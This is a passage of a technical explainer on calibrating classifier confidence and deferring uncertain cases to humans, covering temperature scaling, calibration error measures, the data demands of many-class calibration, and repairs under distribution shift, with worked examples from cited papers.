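# How calibration and confidence-based deferral hold up under distribution shift and with many classes

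## Calibration, deferral and the two conditions that strain them

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a blood sample, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers also give each class a probability, and the highest of these is the classifier's confidence. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 out of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 should be correct. The idea comes from weather forecasting. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 in which rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts that gave it a 40 to 49% chance, so those forecasts were slightly too low.

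Confidence matters in practice largely because it is used to decide when to defer, which means passing a case to a person or a stronger model instead of answering. A laboratory might let a classifier handle the samples it is confident about and send the rest to a technician. Deferral is also called rejection, abstention or selective classification.

Engineers usually calibrate a model's confidence and choose its deferral threshold on data that resemble the training data, often for problems with only a few classes. Both steps can go wrong in use if the new data differ from the training data or if the number of classes, K, is in the hundreds or thousands.

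### From raw scores to confidence

A neural network with K classes produces K raw scores, the logits z₁, …, z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the confidence is 0.67.

Post-hoc calibration adjusts these probabilities after training by fitting a small function on a calibration set, which is labelled data held out from training. The network itself doesn't change. The best-known method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one fitted positive number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the confidence in the example above drops from 0.67 to 0.51. As T grows, the probabilities all approach 1/K, and as T shrinks towards zero, the top class's probability approaches 1. The top class is the same for every positive T, so temperature scaling cannot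 change accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, brought the method to deep networks. They chose the T that minimised the average of −log(probability given to the true class) on the calibration set, and they explicitly assumed that training, validation and test data come from one distribution.

### Calibration with more than two classes

With two classes there is only one sensible meaning of "calibrated". With more there are at least three:

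- **Top-class calibration** looks only at confidence. Among cases with confidence s, a fraction s should be correct.
- **Class-wise calibration** takes each class separately. Among cases where class k received probability s, a fraction s should belong to class k.
- **Full calibration** takes the whole vector. Among cases that received the same K probabilities, the classes should occur in exactly those proportions.

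Full calibration implies both class-wise and top-class calibration. Class-wise calibration is usually considered stronger than top-class calibration but does not strictly imply it, as Silva Filho and colleagues show with 40 cases in four groups of ten.

| Probabilities given to classes 1, 2, 3 | True members of classes 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 2, 4 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 3, 4, 3 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 5, 5, 0 |
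| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 2, 7, 1 |

Class 1 received probability 0.4 in twenty cases and was the true class in eight of them, as calibration requires, and the predictions pass every other class-by-class check too. Yet the twenty predictions with confidence 0.4 (the first two rows) were correct only seven times, a rate of 0.35. The class-wise check misses this because it pools cases where class 1 was the top prediction with cases where it came second, and the errors in the two groups cancel. Confidence-based deferral uses only the highest probability, so top-class calibration is the relevant requirement. A doctor weighing the second and third most likely diagnoses also needs the probabilities of those diagnoses to be calibrated.

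The usual measure of top-class calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It groups predictions by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

Take 1,000 predictions. For 600 of them the confidence is 0.90 and the accuracy 0.80; for the other 400 the confidence is 0.60 and the accuracy 0.55. Then

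ECE = 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.55 − 0.60| = 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08

ECE uses absolute values so that overconfidence in one group does not cancel underconfidence in another. If the 400 had been right 65% of the time, the ECE would still be 0.08, although overall confidence (0.78) and overall accuracy (0.74) would differ by only 0.04. Such errors can still cancel within a group, which is one reason ECE depends somewhat on how the analyst draws the groups. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer network, and temperature scaling reduced it to 1.3%.

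### Deferral by threshold

The standard rule for deferral is to answer when a score reaches a threshold τ and defer otherwise. The score is most often the classifier's confidence. For example, *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses the highest calibrated class probability to decide which cervical smears to refer. The answer rate is the share of inputs that the classifier answers. Papers on selective classification call this share coverage, but in work on prediction sets (lists of plausible classes returned in place of one answer), coverage means how often the list contains the true class.

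In the constructed case, a model with a threshold of 0.70 answers the 600 confident cases and defers the other 400. The error rate on answered cases falls from 30% to 20%, at an answer rate of 60%. Moving the threshold traces a curve of error rate against answer rate. The area under this curve, the AURC, summarizes the trade-off in one number, and lower is better. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses random deferral as a baseline and notes that it leaves the error rate the same at every answer rate. Here, random deferral would give an AURC of 0.30. A perfect ranking, with all 300 errors below all 700 correct answers, would give 0.05. Ranking by confidence gives about 0.22 if the order within each of the two groups is random.

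Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) show in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC puts excessive weight on errors made at the highest confidence, so improving the classifier or its ranking alone can make AURC worse. AURC also depends on both accuracy and confidence ranking, so it usually rises when a classifier becomes less accurate on new data, even if confidence separates errors from correct answers as well as before.

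### Level, ranking and threshold

Three different things can be right or wrong about confidence, and success at one does not bring the others along.

Suppose a calibrator maps 0.90 to 0.80 and 0.60 to 0.55 in the constructed case. Confidence now matches accuracy, so the ECE drops from 0.08 to zero. The order of the predictions doesn't change, so the AURC stays at 0.22. But an operator who kept a threshold of 0.85 from before the correction would go from answering 600 cases to answering none.

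Conversely, a classifier that reported a confidence of 0.70 for all of the 1,000 predictions would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would be useless for choosing which cases to defer.

In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) found the same separation between calibration and ranking quality in real classifiers. They tested seven code models on finding vulnerable C functions and predicting defects. For one model, CodeBERT, they scored predictions by entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. They then corrected the scores with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function. ECE fell from 12.9% to 2.2%, but the quality of the accept-or-defer ranking, measured as average accuracy over all deferral rates, stayed near 0.754.

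A calibrator that preserves the order of confidence between cases does not change which cases are above the threshold at a given answer rate. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) make this point in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* and add that temperature scaling is a partial exception. It preserves the order of logits within one prediction but not always the order of confidence between two predictions. For example, a case with probabilities (0.62, 0.19, 0.19) has higher confidence than one with (0.60, 0.39, 0.01), but after scaling with T = 2 its confidence is 0.47 and the other's is 0.52. The order changes because the first case's remaining probability is split evenly between two classes, while the other's is almost all on one. This cannot happen with two classes. In Rabanser and Papernot's CIFAR-100 experiments, temperature scaling clearly improved ECE but left the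 shortfall against a perfect ranking largely unchanged, so the effect of reordering appears to be minor.

The threshold needs separate treatment because it is a fixed number, chosen on old data to achieve some error rate or answer rate on new data. If top-class calibration holds exactly on the new data, the error rate among answered cases equals the average of one minus their confidence, so a threshold of 0.85 guarantees an error rate of at most 15% among those cases. Calibration does not determine how many cases will clear the threshold.

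### A worked example: sorting virus cargo

*Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (Das, Dasgupta and Dutta, 2025) combines calibration and deferral in one system. Gene therapy uses adeno-associated viruses to carry genetic material into cells, and manufacturers need to know whether each particle is empty or carries single-stranded or double-stranded DNA. Das and colleagues trained a network on 1,241 electrical signals from particles passing through a nanopore and tested it on 310 more. It misclassified 52 of them (16.8%).

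The system first calibrates the probabilities, then computes a "reliability score" for each prediction and defers those that score too low. Calibration alone removed one error. With deferral, the system sent 107 cases (34.5%) to a human expert and made 14 errors on the 203 it answered (6.9%). Deferral caught 37 of the 51 errors left after calibration, where random deferral would have caught about 18, but it also sent about 70 correct predictions to the expert.

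The choice of calibrator made almost no difference. Das and colleagues repeated the test at the same deferral rate with other calibrators, including Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter logistic curve for each class. The last two columns below follow from the capture rates they report.

| Calibrator | ECE | Errors before deferral | Errors deferred | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.016 | 52 | 37 | 15 |
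| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 52 | 38 | 14 |
| Platt scaling | 0.021 | 48 | 34 | 14 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.034 | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Das and colleagues' map | 0.022 | 51 | 37 | 14 |

Every version makes 14 or 15 errors on the cases it answers. The raw network has the lowest ECE, although with 310 cases, differences this small may well be noise. Das and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from deferring, not from their particular calibrator.

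The threshold did less well than the ranking, even with no deliberate change in the data. It was meant to keep the error rate on answered cases at or below 5%, but the rate was 6.9%. That is fourteen errors where 5% would allow ten, a difference that could be due to chance. But the threshold and the calibration map were both fitted on the same 1,241 signals used to train the network, and a network tends to look better on its training data than it is. Raising the threshold enough to defer 41.3% of cases still left an error rate of 5.5%.

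### The reliability score is confidence in another form

The reliability score looks like a richer quantity than confidence. It starts from the Fisher–Rao distance, a standard way of measuring how far apart two probability vectors p and q are:

d(p, q) = 2 arccos(√(p₁q₁) + … + √(p_K q_K))

Das and colleagues measure the distance from the calibrated probability vector to the point of complete certainty in the predicted class, where that class has probability 1 and the rest have 0. Because the terms for the other classes are zero, the distance simplifies to d = 2 arccos(√p), where p is the top probability in the calibrated vector. The score is R = exp(−λd) for some positive constant λ.

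As the top probability rises, its square root rises, the arccosine falls, and R rises. So R ranks cases in exactly the same order as calibrated confidence, for any number of classes and any λ. With λ = 1, their threshold of R ≥ 0.4451 means answering when calibrated confidence is at least 0.845.

This explains two of Das and colleagues' robustness results. They found the same error-detection performance for every λ they tried between 0.5 and 2, as the algebra guarantees. They found similar performance when they used the top probability directly instead of R, and the two must perform identically if both start from the same calibrated probabilities. It also weakens part of their motivation, because the score can't distinguish samples that have the same probabilities. They offer it as the way to tell apart an easy and a hard sample for which a calibrated classifier may output the same (0.7,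 0.2, 0.1), but both samples get R = 0.31 and the system defers both. For deferral, their method is therefore equivalent to thresholding confidence, and experimental findings about confidence-based deferral apply to it directly.

Das and colleagues list two conditions they did not test: distribution shift, and many more classes than three.

### When the data shift

Source data is the data used for training and calibration, and target data is the data the model receives in use. Here x is an input and y is its true class. Researchers classify shifts by what stays the same between the source and target data.

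In covariate shift, the inputs change but the probability of each class given an input, p(y|x), does not. For example, a bird-identification app trained on daylight photographs might be used at dusk, when the pictures are dimmer but a picture of a robin is still a picture of a robin. Calibration can fail even though p(y|x) is unchanged, because it depends on average accuracy over all inputs that receive the same confidence. Suppose half of the app's predictions at confidence 0.90 are for sharp photographs, where it is right 98% of the time, and half are for blurred ones, where it is right 82% of the time. Its average accuracy is 0.90, so it is calibrated at that level. If all the photographs taken at dusk are blurred, accuracy at the same confidence falls to 0.82.

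Under label shift, the class frequencies change, but what each class looks like, p(x|y), does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia detector trained on chest X-rays when 0.1% of patients had the disease and still used during an outbreak. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray but is more common. If the true rate rises from 0.1% to 5%, the odds of pneumonia for any given X-ray rise by a factor of about 53. A patient whose correct probability of pneumonia was 10% now has a correct probability of about 85%, but the detector still predicts "no pneumonia" with confidence 0.90.

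Joint shift is the general case, in which inputs and labels both change and neither relation has to hold. In spam filtering, for example, emails about an undelivered parcel may be nearly all genuine one year. Fraudsters then adopt the wording, and the same sentence mostly signals fraud, while fraud as a whole looks different and makes up a different share of the mail. Covariate and label shift are special cases, and Tasche (2026) places them in a common framework in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*. He also repeats a warning from earlier work that training data are of no use for prediction if the data change arbitrarily.

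Moreo (2025) notes in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that calibration is typically defined with respect to a specific distribution, so there is no general reason for it to carry over to another. Deferral can also fail under shift.

### When the classes multiply

The trouble with many classes is easiest to see in the number of quantities a calibrator has to learn. Das and colleagues' map first rewrites the K probabilities as K − 1 log-ratios, log(p₁/p_K), log(p₂/p_K) and so on, each comparing one class with the last. It then multiplies this list by a matrix A with (K − 1) rows and (K − 1) columns, adds a list b of K − 1 numbers, and converts the result back to probabilities. Before any constraints, the free entries number

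(K − 1)² + (K − 1) = K(K − 1)

That is 6 for three classes and 999,000 for a thousand. One of the constraints Das and colleagues impose fixes the sum of A's diagonal at K − 1, which removes only one entry. Their fitted matrix does not quite satisfy this constraint, since its diagonal sums to 2.23 instead of 2. They also penalise departures of A from the matrix that changes nothing.

Their map multiplies logit differences by a full matrix, since the log-ratio log(p_k/p_K) equals z_k − z_K. Guo and colleagues tested a very similar map, matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits themselves. It cut ECE from 4.6% to 1.0% for their 110-layer network on ten classes. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, with 5,000 images to fit on, it raised ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 25,000 images for calibration, the fit did not converge. Guo and colleagues expected any calibrator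 with tens of thousands of parameters to overfit a small validation set, even with a penalty. A strong enough penalty would prevent overfitting, but only by leaving the probabilities almost unchanged.

Temperature scaling has one parameter however many classes there are, and can work with thousands of them, but it cannot treat classes differently. Doing so helped in the virus example, where the network had been assigning too little probability to single-stranded DNA, the hardest of the three cargoes. The six-parameter map cut the class-wise ECE for that class from 0.042 to 0.027 and raised the share of such particles it recognised from 71.9% to 77.2%, but slightly worsened calibration for empty particles. The single-stranded results rest on 57 examples among the 310 test cases. With a thousand classes, 310 cases would leave at least 690 classes with no examples.

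## What has been proved about calibration as classes multiply

Full calibration requires predicted probabilities to match actual class frequencies for every combination of probabilities a classifier can output, and with many classes there are too many combinations to check. Testing this the way ECE tests confidence would mean sorting predictions into cells with similar probability vectors and comparing predicted with actual frequencies in each. K probabilities that sum to one have K − 1 free values, so dividing the range of each into B intervals gives up to B^(K−1) cells. With ten intervals, that is up to 10 cells for two classes, 100 for three and a billion for ten.

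The crude count is too high, because the probabilities in most of those cells would add up to more than one. Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025), in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓₚ Error*, bound the number of possible cells by the binomial coefficient C(B + K, K) for B intervals and K classes. With ten intervals, that is about 185,000 cells for ten classes and 3 × 10²³ for a thousand. The bound grows polynomially in K if the number of intervals is fixed, but intervals of width 0.1 are very coarse for a thousand classes, since 0.001 and 0.09 fall in the same one. If the interval width is 1/K, the bound grows roughly as 4^K.

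*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) typically required 1,000 predictions in a cell before splitting it further. Even with five classes and ten intervals, the bound is 3,003 cells, so filling them all to that level would take about three million labelled cases. Gupta and Ramdas (2021) say in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* that full calibration becomes infeasible to achieve or verify at four or five classes.

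### Why a cleverer test does not help

Counting cells leaves open whether some test could manage without them. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, proved that none can do so for every classifier. They measure a classifier's distance from calibration as the smallest average change in its probabilities, summed over classes, that would make it fully calibrated. Suppose a test must accept every fully calibrated classifier and reject every classifier at distance ε or more, each with probability at least 2/3. For large enough K, the number of labelled cases it needs is at least

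n ≥ (c/ε)^((K−1)/2)

where c is a positive constant that they do not compute. If c/ε were 2, a hundred classes would require about 800 trillion cases.

The proof compares two situations in which the classifier outputs one of N well-separated probability vectors, each equally often. In the first, a new class is drawn from the vector's probabilities every time, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated. In the second, a class is drawn once for each vector and then kept. The vector (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) might then always come with class 2, and the classifier is badly wrong. The two situations look identical until some vector appears twice. By the birthday paradox, that takes about √N cases, or roughly 1,200 for an even chance of a repeat among a million vectors. The number of well-separated vectors grows exponentially with the number of classes, K, so the number of cases needed to see a repeat does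 too.

This result is for the worst case. A particular classifier may be easier to test, because real networks do not spread their outputs evenly over exponentially many vectors. Calibration itself is still easy to achieve, since a predictor that always outputs the overall class frequencies is calibrated. As *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) notes, the lower bounds mainly concern auditing or improving an existing predictor, which is also the situation in post-hoc calibration.

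Assuming that calibration errors vary smoothly with the predicted probabilities helps, but not enough. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *T-Cal*, showed that the smallest full-calibration error detectable from n cases is then of order

n^(−2s/(4s+K−1))

where s measures the smoothness. Take s = 1. To halve the detectable error, an analyst needs about 6 times as much data with two classes, 90 times as much with ten, and 3 × 10¹⁵ times as much with a hundred. When Lee and colleagues tested real image classifiers with up to 1,000 classes, they checked only whether the top prediction was right, which turns the task into a two-class problem.

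### Weaker demands that data can support

Class-wise calibration needs far less data, because each class involves only one probability at a time, but it does not guarantee that sums of probabilities are calibrated. Gopalan and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to know whether a picture shows either a cat or a dog, and adds the two probabilities. The thirty constructed cases below, in groups of ten, show how such a sum can be miscalibrated.

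| Probabilities for cat, dog, car, boat | True members | Predicted "cat or dog" | Actual "cat or dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Each class passes its own check. For example, cat received a probability of 0.2 in twenty cases and was correct in four of them. But the sum is still wrong in every row.

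Gopalan and colleagues propose a demand between class-wise and full calibration, which they call projected smooth calibration. Let p be the predicted vector, and let y_k be 1 if class k is the true class and 0 otherwise. The error is the largest value that

E[ w₁(p)(y₁ − p₁) + … + w_K(p)(y_K − p_K) ]

can take when each weight w_k depends on p only through a weighted sum of its entries, lies between −1 and 1, and changes gradually with that sum. If this error is small, then for any set of classes, such as all the animals, the summed probability is close to that of some perfectly calibrated yes-or-no predictor.

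Checking this takes on the order of K^(O(1/ε)) cases and computing steps, where ε is now the tolerated error. That is polynomial in K for a fixed tolerance, but the exponent grows as the tolerance shrinks. If the hidden constant were 1, a tolerance of 0.1 with a thousand classes would require 10³⁰ steps. Gopalan and colleagues also proved, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, that some growth in the exponent is unavoidable. If the gradual weights are replaced by sharp cut-offs, such as acting whenever the summed animal probability exceeds 0.8, guarantees need only polynomially many cases, but under the same assumptions no algorithm can provide them in polynomial time.

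Bairaktari and Nguyen relax the measure of error and keep the full vector. For each cell and class they multiply the gap between predicted and actual frequency by the share of predictions in the cell. They then raise these products to a power p, add them up and take the p-th root. With p = 1 this is ECE extended to the full vector. For any p above 1, they give an algorithm that brings the error below ε and leaves squared error almost unchanged or better. Apart from logarithmic factors, the data it needs do not depend on K:

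n ≈ (2^(1/(p−1)) / ε^(p/(p−1)))²

For ε = 0.1 this gives 100 cases when only the worst cell counts (p = ∞), 40,000 at p = 2, and 10²⁸ at p = 1.1. Fewer cases are needed at higher p because rare cells get little weight. The uncalibrated classifier in Gopalan and colleagues' proof would therefore pass easily. With a million equally frequent vectors, its error at p = 2 is about 0.001, although nearly all its probabilities are wrong.

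### One temperature or one per class

Many methods avoid the problem by targeting a weaker form of calibration. *h-calibration* (2025) observes that numerous recalibration methods model and evaluate only top-class or class-wise calibration. Calibrating only the predicted class leaves two outcomes, right or wrong, so the calibration data can be pooled across all K classes.

Pooling classes can hide large differences between them. In an example from Gupta and Ramdas, a model predicts one disease for half its patients and a second disease for the rest, always with confidence 0.6. Its predictions are correct for 20% of the first group and 100% of the second. Average accuracy is 60%, so top-class calibration is perfect, but the 0.6 confidence is misleading for every patient. A natural remedy is to fit a separate temperature for each predicted class.

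*On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence* (Zhao, Chen and Oymak, 2020) bounds how much worse the fitted temperatures can be than the best possible ones, measured by the calibration loss on new data from the same distribution. For one shared temperature fitted on n cases, the bound shrinks roughly as 1/√n and does not depend on the number of classes, K. For a separate temperature per class, it shrinks as √(K/n), provided the model predicts all classes about equally often, because each temperature is fitted on only about n/K cases. With separate temperatures, going from ten classes to a thousand therefore takes 100 times as much calibration data for the same guarantee. Zhao and colleagues argue that the data needed must grow in proportion to K because there are K numbers to fit, but they prove only upper bounds, not a matching lower bound. They also allow a compromise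 in which each class's temperature may differ from a shared one only by a set amount.

The experiments used 5,000 calibration images and randomly corrupted 30% of the training labels in half the classes. "Worst class" is the highest ECE on predictions of any single class.

| Data | Calibration | ECE | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 6.5% | 21.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | One temperature | 3.7% | 13.9% |
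| CIFAR-10 | One per class | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 3.8% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | One temperature | 3.6% | 32.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | One per class | 3.2% | 23.7% |

Separate temperatures helped in both cases, but much less with 100 classes. This is consistent with the bound, since there were only about 50 images per class for fitting. The evidence is weak, though, because the networks also differed between the two datasets, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to CIFAR-10 being easier to overfit.

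### When the best temperature is not good enough

These bounds compare a fitted temperature with the best one, so they don't measure how well the best one works. In *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, Chidambaram and Ge (2023) found conditions under which even the best temperature leaves an error that grows with the number of classes.

Their simplest case puts the inputs on a line. Classes come in pairs, and different pairs lie far apart. Each class is spread evenly over an interval of length 1. Within a pair, the second interval starts a distance α after the first, so α is the separation between the two classes. The intervals coincide at α = 0 and only touch at α = 1. Where they overlap, the correct probability of each class is one half.

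The classifier must satisfy two conditions:

- **It fits its training labels with near-certainty.** At each training point, the logit of the labelled class exceeds every other logit by more than log K, and the other logits lie within a constant of each other.
- **It varies little nearby.** Around enough of the training points, the labelled class's logit barely changes within a small distance.

Training points from both classes are scattered through the region where the classes overlap, and many have no training point from the other class very close by. Around such a point, the model confidently predicts that point's label, although the other class is just as likely. With enough training data, these neighbourhoods cover a fixed fraction of the overlap.

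Chidambaram and Ge then choose T with full knowledge of the true probabilities, so a small calibration set can't be to blame. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(true probability / predicted probability) when the classes follow the true probabilities. With high probability over the training data, the error after scaling is at least of order

(1 − α − 1/K) log K

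The bound, which is stated up to a constant factor, rises with both the overlap and the number of classes, and goes to zero as α approaches 1. A second theorem extends the bound to inputs of any dimension, where each overlapping class shares its region with a limited number of others.

This is because a temperature cannot single out the second plausible class. Suppose the labelled class has a high logit and the other K − 1 classes have equal low ones. Raising T moves probability away from the labelled class but spreads it evenly over all the others, so the second plausible class gets at most 1/K, though its true probability is 1/2. A uniform guess, the limit of very large T, has an excess log loss of log(K/2) on the overlap. This is 1.61 nats (units of natural logarithm) with ten classes and 6.21 with a thousand.

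A finite temperature does somewhat better. In this example, the best T for overlapping inputs gives the labelled class a probability of exactly 1/2 and divides the rest among the other classes. The resulting error is ½ log(K − 1), or 1.10 nats with ten classes and 3.45 with a thousand. Chidambaram and Ge's description of the scaled model as asymptotically no better than random is therefore true of how fast the error grows, but not of its actual size.

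Mixup trains a network on blends of two examples, with their labels blended in the same proportion, which forces its predictions to change gradually between the examples. Chidambaram and Ge propose a generalised version as a remedy and prove that it keeps the error below a constant regardless of the overlap, under further assumptions about how the data are arranged.

### What the experiments add

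Chidambaram and Ge compared ordinary training followed by temperature scaling against Mixup training without scaling. One test used two classes drawn from 300-dimensional Gaussians whose means differed by a fixed amount in every coordinate. The others used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits. To make the image classes overlap, they paired each class with another and changed a share of its training labels to the other class. The loss below is the average of −log(probability given to the true class). The column for a uniform guess is log K, where K is the number of classes.

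| Data and number of classes | Overlap | Loss: scaled | Loss: Mixup | Loss: uniform guess | ECE: scaled | ECE: Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussians, 2 | Shift 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 4.1% | 11.6% |
| Gaussians, 2 | Shift 0.01 | 4.30 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 46.9% | 19.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | No switched labels | 2.01 | 0.82 | 2.30 | 22.6% | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 50% switched | 5.95 | 1.77 | 2.30 | 55.4% | 17.6% |
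| CIFAR-100, 100 | No switched labels | 5.50 | 2.46 | 4.61 | 43.7% | 8.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 | 50% switched | 8.02 | 3.54 | 4.61 | 58.5% | 6.5% |
| SVHN, 10 | No switched labels | 0.69 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 7.0% | 9.2% |
| SVHN, 10 | 50% switched | 4.18 | 1.50 | 2.30 | 48.0% | 13.1% |

More overlap made the scaled models much worse, as the theorem predicts, and usually affected Mixup less. Mixup's lower loss on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 comes partly from its higher accuracy. On SVHN, the ordinary models were more accurate but still had higher loss.

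But the comparison is unfair to temperature scaling. A large enough T makes the model's prediction nearly uniform, so the best temperature should never do noticeably worse than a uniform guess. In five of the eight rows, including CIFAR-100 with no switched labels, the scaled model does far worse. The temperatures that Chidambaram and Ge fitted must therefore have been well below the best. Scaling also cut the loss by 8 to 10% in every image setting, whatever the noise, which suggests that fitting stopped early at about the same T each time. They attribute the small gains to training without the usual regularisation, such as data augmentation and weight decay. That may explain why the models were so overconfident, but not why they were still worse than a uniform guess after scaling.

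The experiments also provide little evidence about the log K term, because they vary overlap within each dataset but change K only between datasets, along with the images and task difficulty.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns the whole probability vector, so its error can grow with the number of classes even when top-class calibration is perfect. Suppose α = 0.5 and a model gives every input one high logit and K − 1 equal low ones. It is always right outside the overlap and right half the time inside it, so its accuracy is 75%. The best temperature sets its confidence to 0.75 everywhere, which makes ECE zero for any K. But the average divergence from the true probabilities rises from 0.77 nats with ten classes to 1.94 with a thousand. Deferral is useless here because the confidence is constant, and this is equally true for any K.

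The theorem also requires the wrong classes' logits to stay close together, which excludes some networks with little error. For example, if a network gave an overlapping input logits of 14 and 13 for the two plausible classes and 0 for the rest, its error would be only 0.12 nats even with a thousand classes and no scaling. In Chidambaram and Ge's own networks, the highest logit exceeded the second by 13 to 16 on average over the training data, which supports the assumption of near-certainty. They do not report the remaining logits, so it is unclear whether the second-highest logit was well above the others.

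Many networks do not fit their training labels so completely. Zhao and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 with 30% of the labels in half the classes corrupted. The network was underconfident on those classes, with average confidence of 62.7% and accuracy of 68.9%. They attribute this to stopping training before the network had fitted all the noisy labels. Some recent image models are also underconfident. The theorem does not apply to a model that lacks high confidence in its training labels.

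## What can and cannot be recovered after a shift without new labels

As the bird-identification example showed, a change in the mix of inputs can break calibration even when p(y|x) stays fixed. Suppose a classifier gives confidence 0.7 to every case in two equally large groups, and is right for 90% of group A and 50% of group B, so it is calibrated. If the mix changes to 10% A and 90% B, accuracy falls to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54, but confidence stays at 0.7. With a deferral threshold of 0.65, the classifier still answers every case, and its error rate rises from 30% to 46%.

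An operator with no labels for the new data can sometimes repair the damage from a shift, but every repair depends on an assumption about what stayed the same.

### Weighting old cases to resemble new ones

Under covariate shift, the standard repair is importance weighting. Each labelled source case counts in proportion to

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p(x) and q(x) are the densities of input x in the source and target data. The formula contains no labels, so unlabelled target inputs are enough to estimate it. In the example, cases from group A get weight 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and cases from group B get 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted accuracy at confidence 0.7 is then 0.54, and a calibrator fitted to the weighted cases maps 0.7 to 0.54. This corrects the level of confidence but not the ranking, because both groups still share one value.

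The weights exist only if every kind of input in the target also occurs in the source. If the target contains a third group that the source lacks, reweighting A and B cannot show how accurate the classifier is on that group.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, tested weighting on conformal prediction, a method for building prediction sets and intervals. The method scores how badly the prediction missed in each calibration case, then sets a cut-off above a chosen share of the scores, such as 90%. The weighted version weights each score by w(x). The researchers created a covariate shift by resampling from a dataset of 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90% intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting with the true w(x) raised coverage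 under the shift to 90.8%, but coverage varied more from split to split.

The extra variation arises because a few heavily weighted cases can dominate. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of cases is

n_eff = (w₁ + … + w_n)² / (w₁² + … + w_n²)

With 1,000 calibration cases split evenly between groups A and B, the weights above give an effective sample size of 610. If only 10 of the 1,000 had come from group B, each of those 10 would need a weight of 90, and the effective sample size would be about 12.

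*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows that using the largest weight alone can exaggerate the loss. In one example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the source data and about 1% of the target, so its members each get a weight of about 21, while everyone else gets 0.99. Under worst-case bounds, the calibration set counts as 21 times smaller than it is. Pournaderi proves that, for prediction sets meant to miss the truth 5% of the time, the main term depends instead on the average weight over the 5% of the target where weights are highest. In this example, that average is 5.2. A lower bound for any threshold rule depends on the average squared weight in the source data, which is only 1.2. With 10,000 calibration cases, the factors of 21, 5.2 and 1.2 correspond to effective sizes of about 480, 1,900 and 8,300.

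These calculations take the weights as known. For photographs, estimating w(x) means comparing two densities over thousands of pixel values.

### Reweighting by class frequency

Label shift needs only one weight per class: w_k, the frequency of class k in the target divided by its frequency in the source. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats the two repairs as one strategy, with weights proportional to the ratio between the target and source distributions. If the source probabilities p₁, …, p_K are correct, Bayes' rule gives the correct target probabilities:

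p′_k = w_k p_k / (w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K)

*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) illustrates the need for correction with two classes that are equally common in the source data but make up 20% and 80% of the target data. A classifier that outputs the exact source probabilities is miscalibrated on the target. When it gives the second class a probability of 0.5, that class is correct 80% of the time. Correcting for the new class proportions raises a probability of 0.4 for the second class to 0.73. Unlike temperature scaling, this correction can therefore change the predicted class.

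Lipton and colleagues estimate the class weights from the classifier's own predictions. Suppose half the people in the source data are sick, and a medical test gives the right result for 80% of sick people and 80% of healthy people. In the target data, 68% of people test positive. If s is the share of people in the target who are sick, then 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.68, so s = 0.8. With K classes there are K such equations, and their solution is unstable if the classifier often confuses some of the classes.

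Podkopaev and Ramdas bound the calibration error that remains after the correction. They sort predictions into bins with similar probability vectors and, within each bin, add up the absolute errors over all classes:

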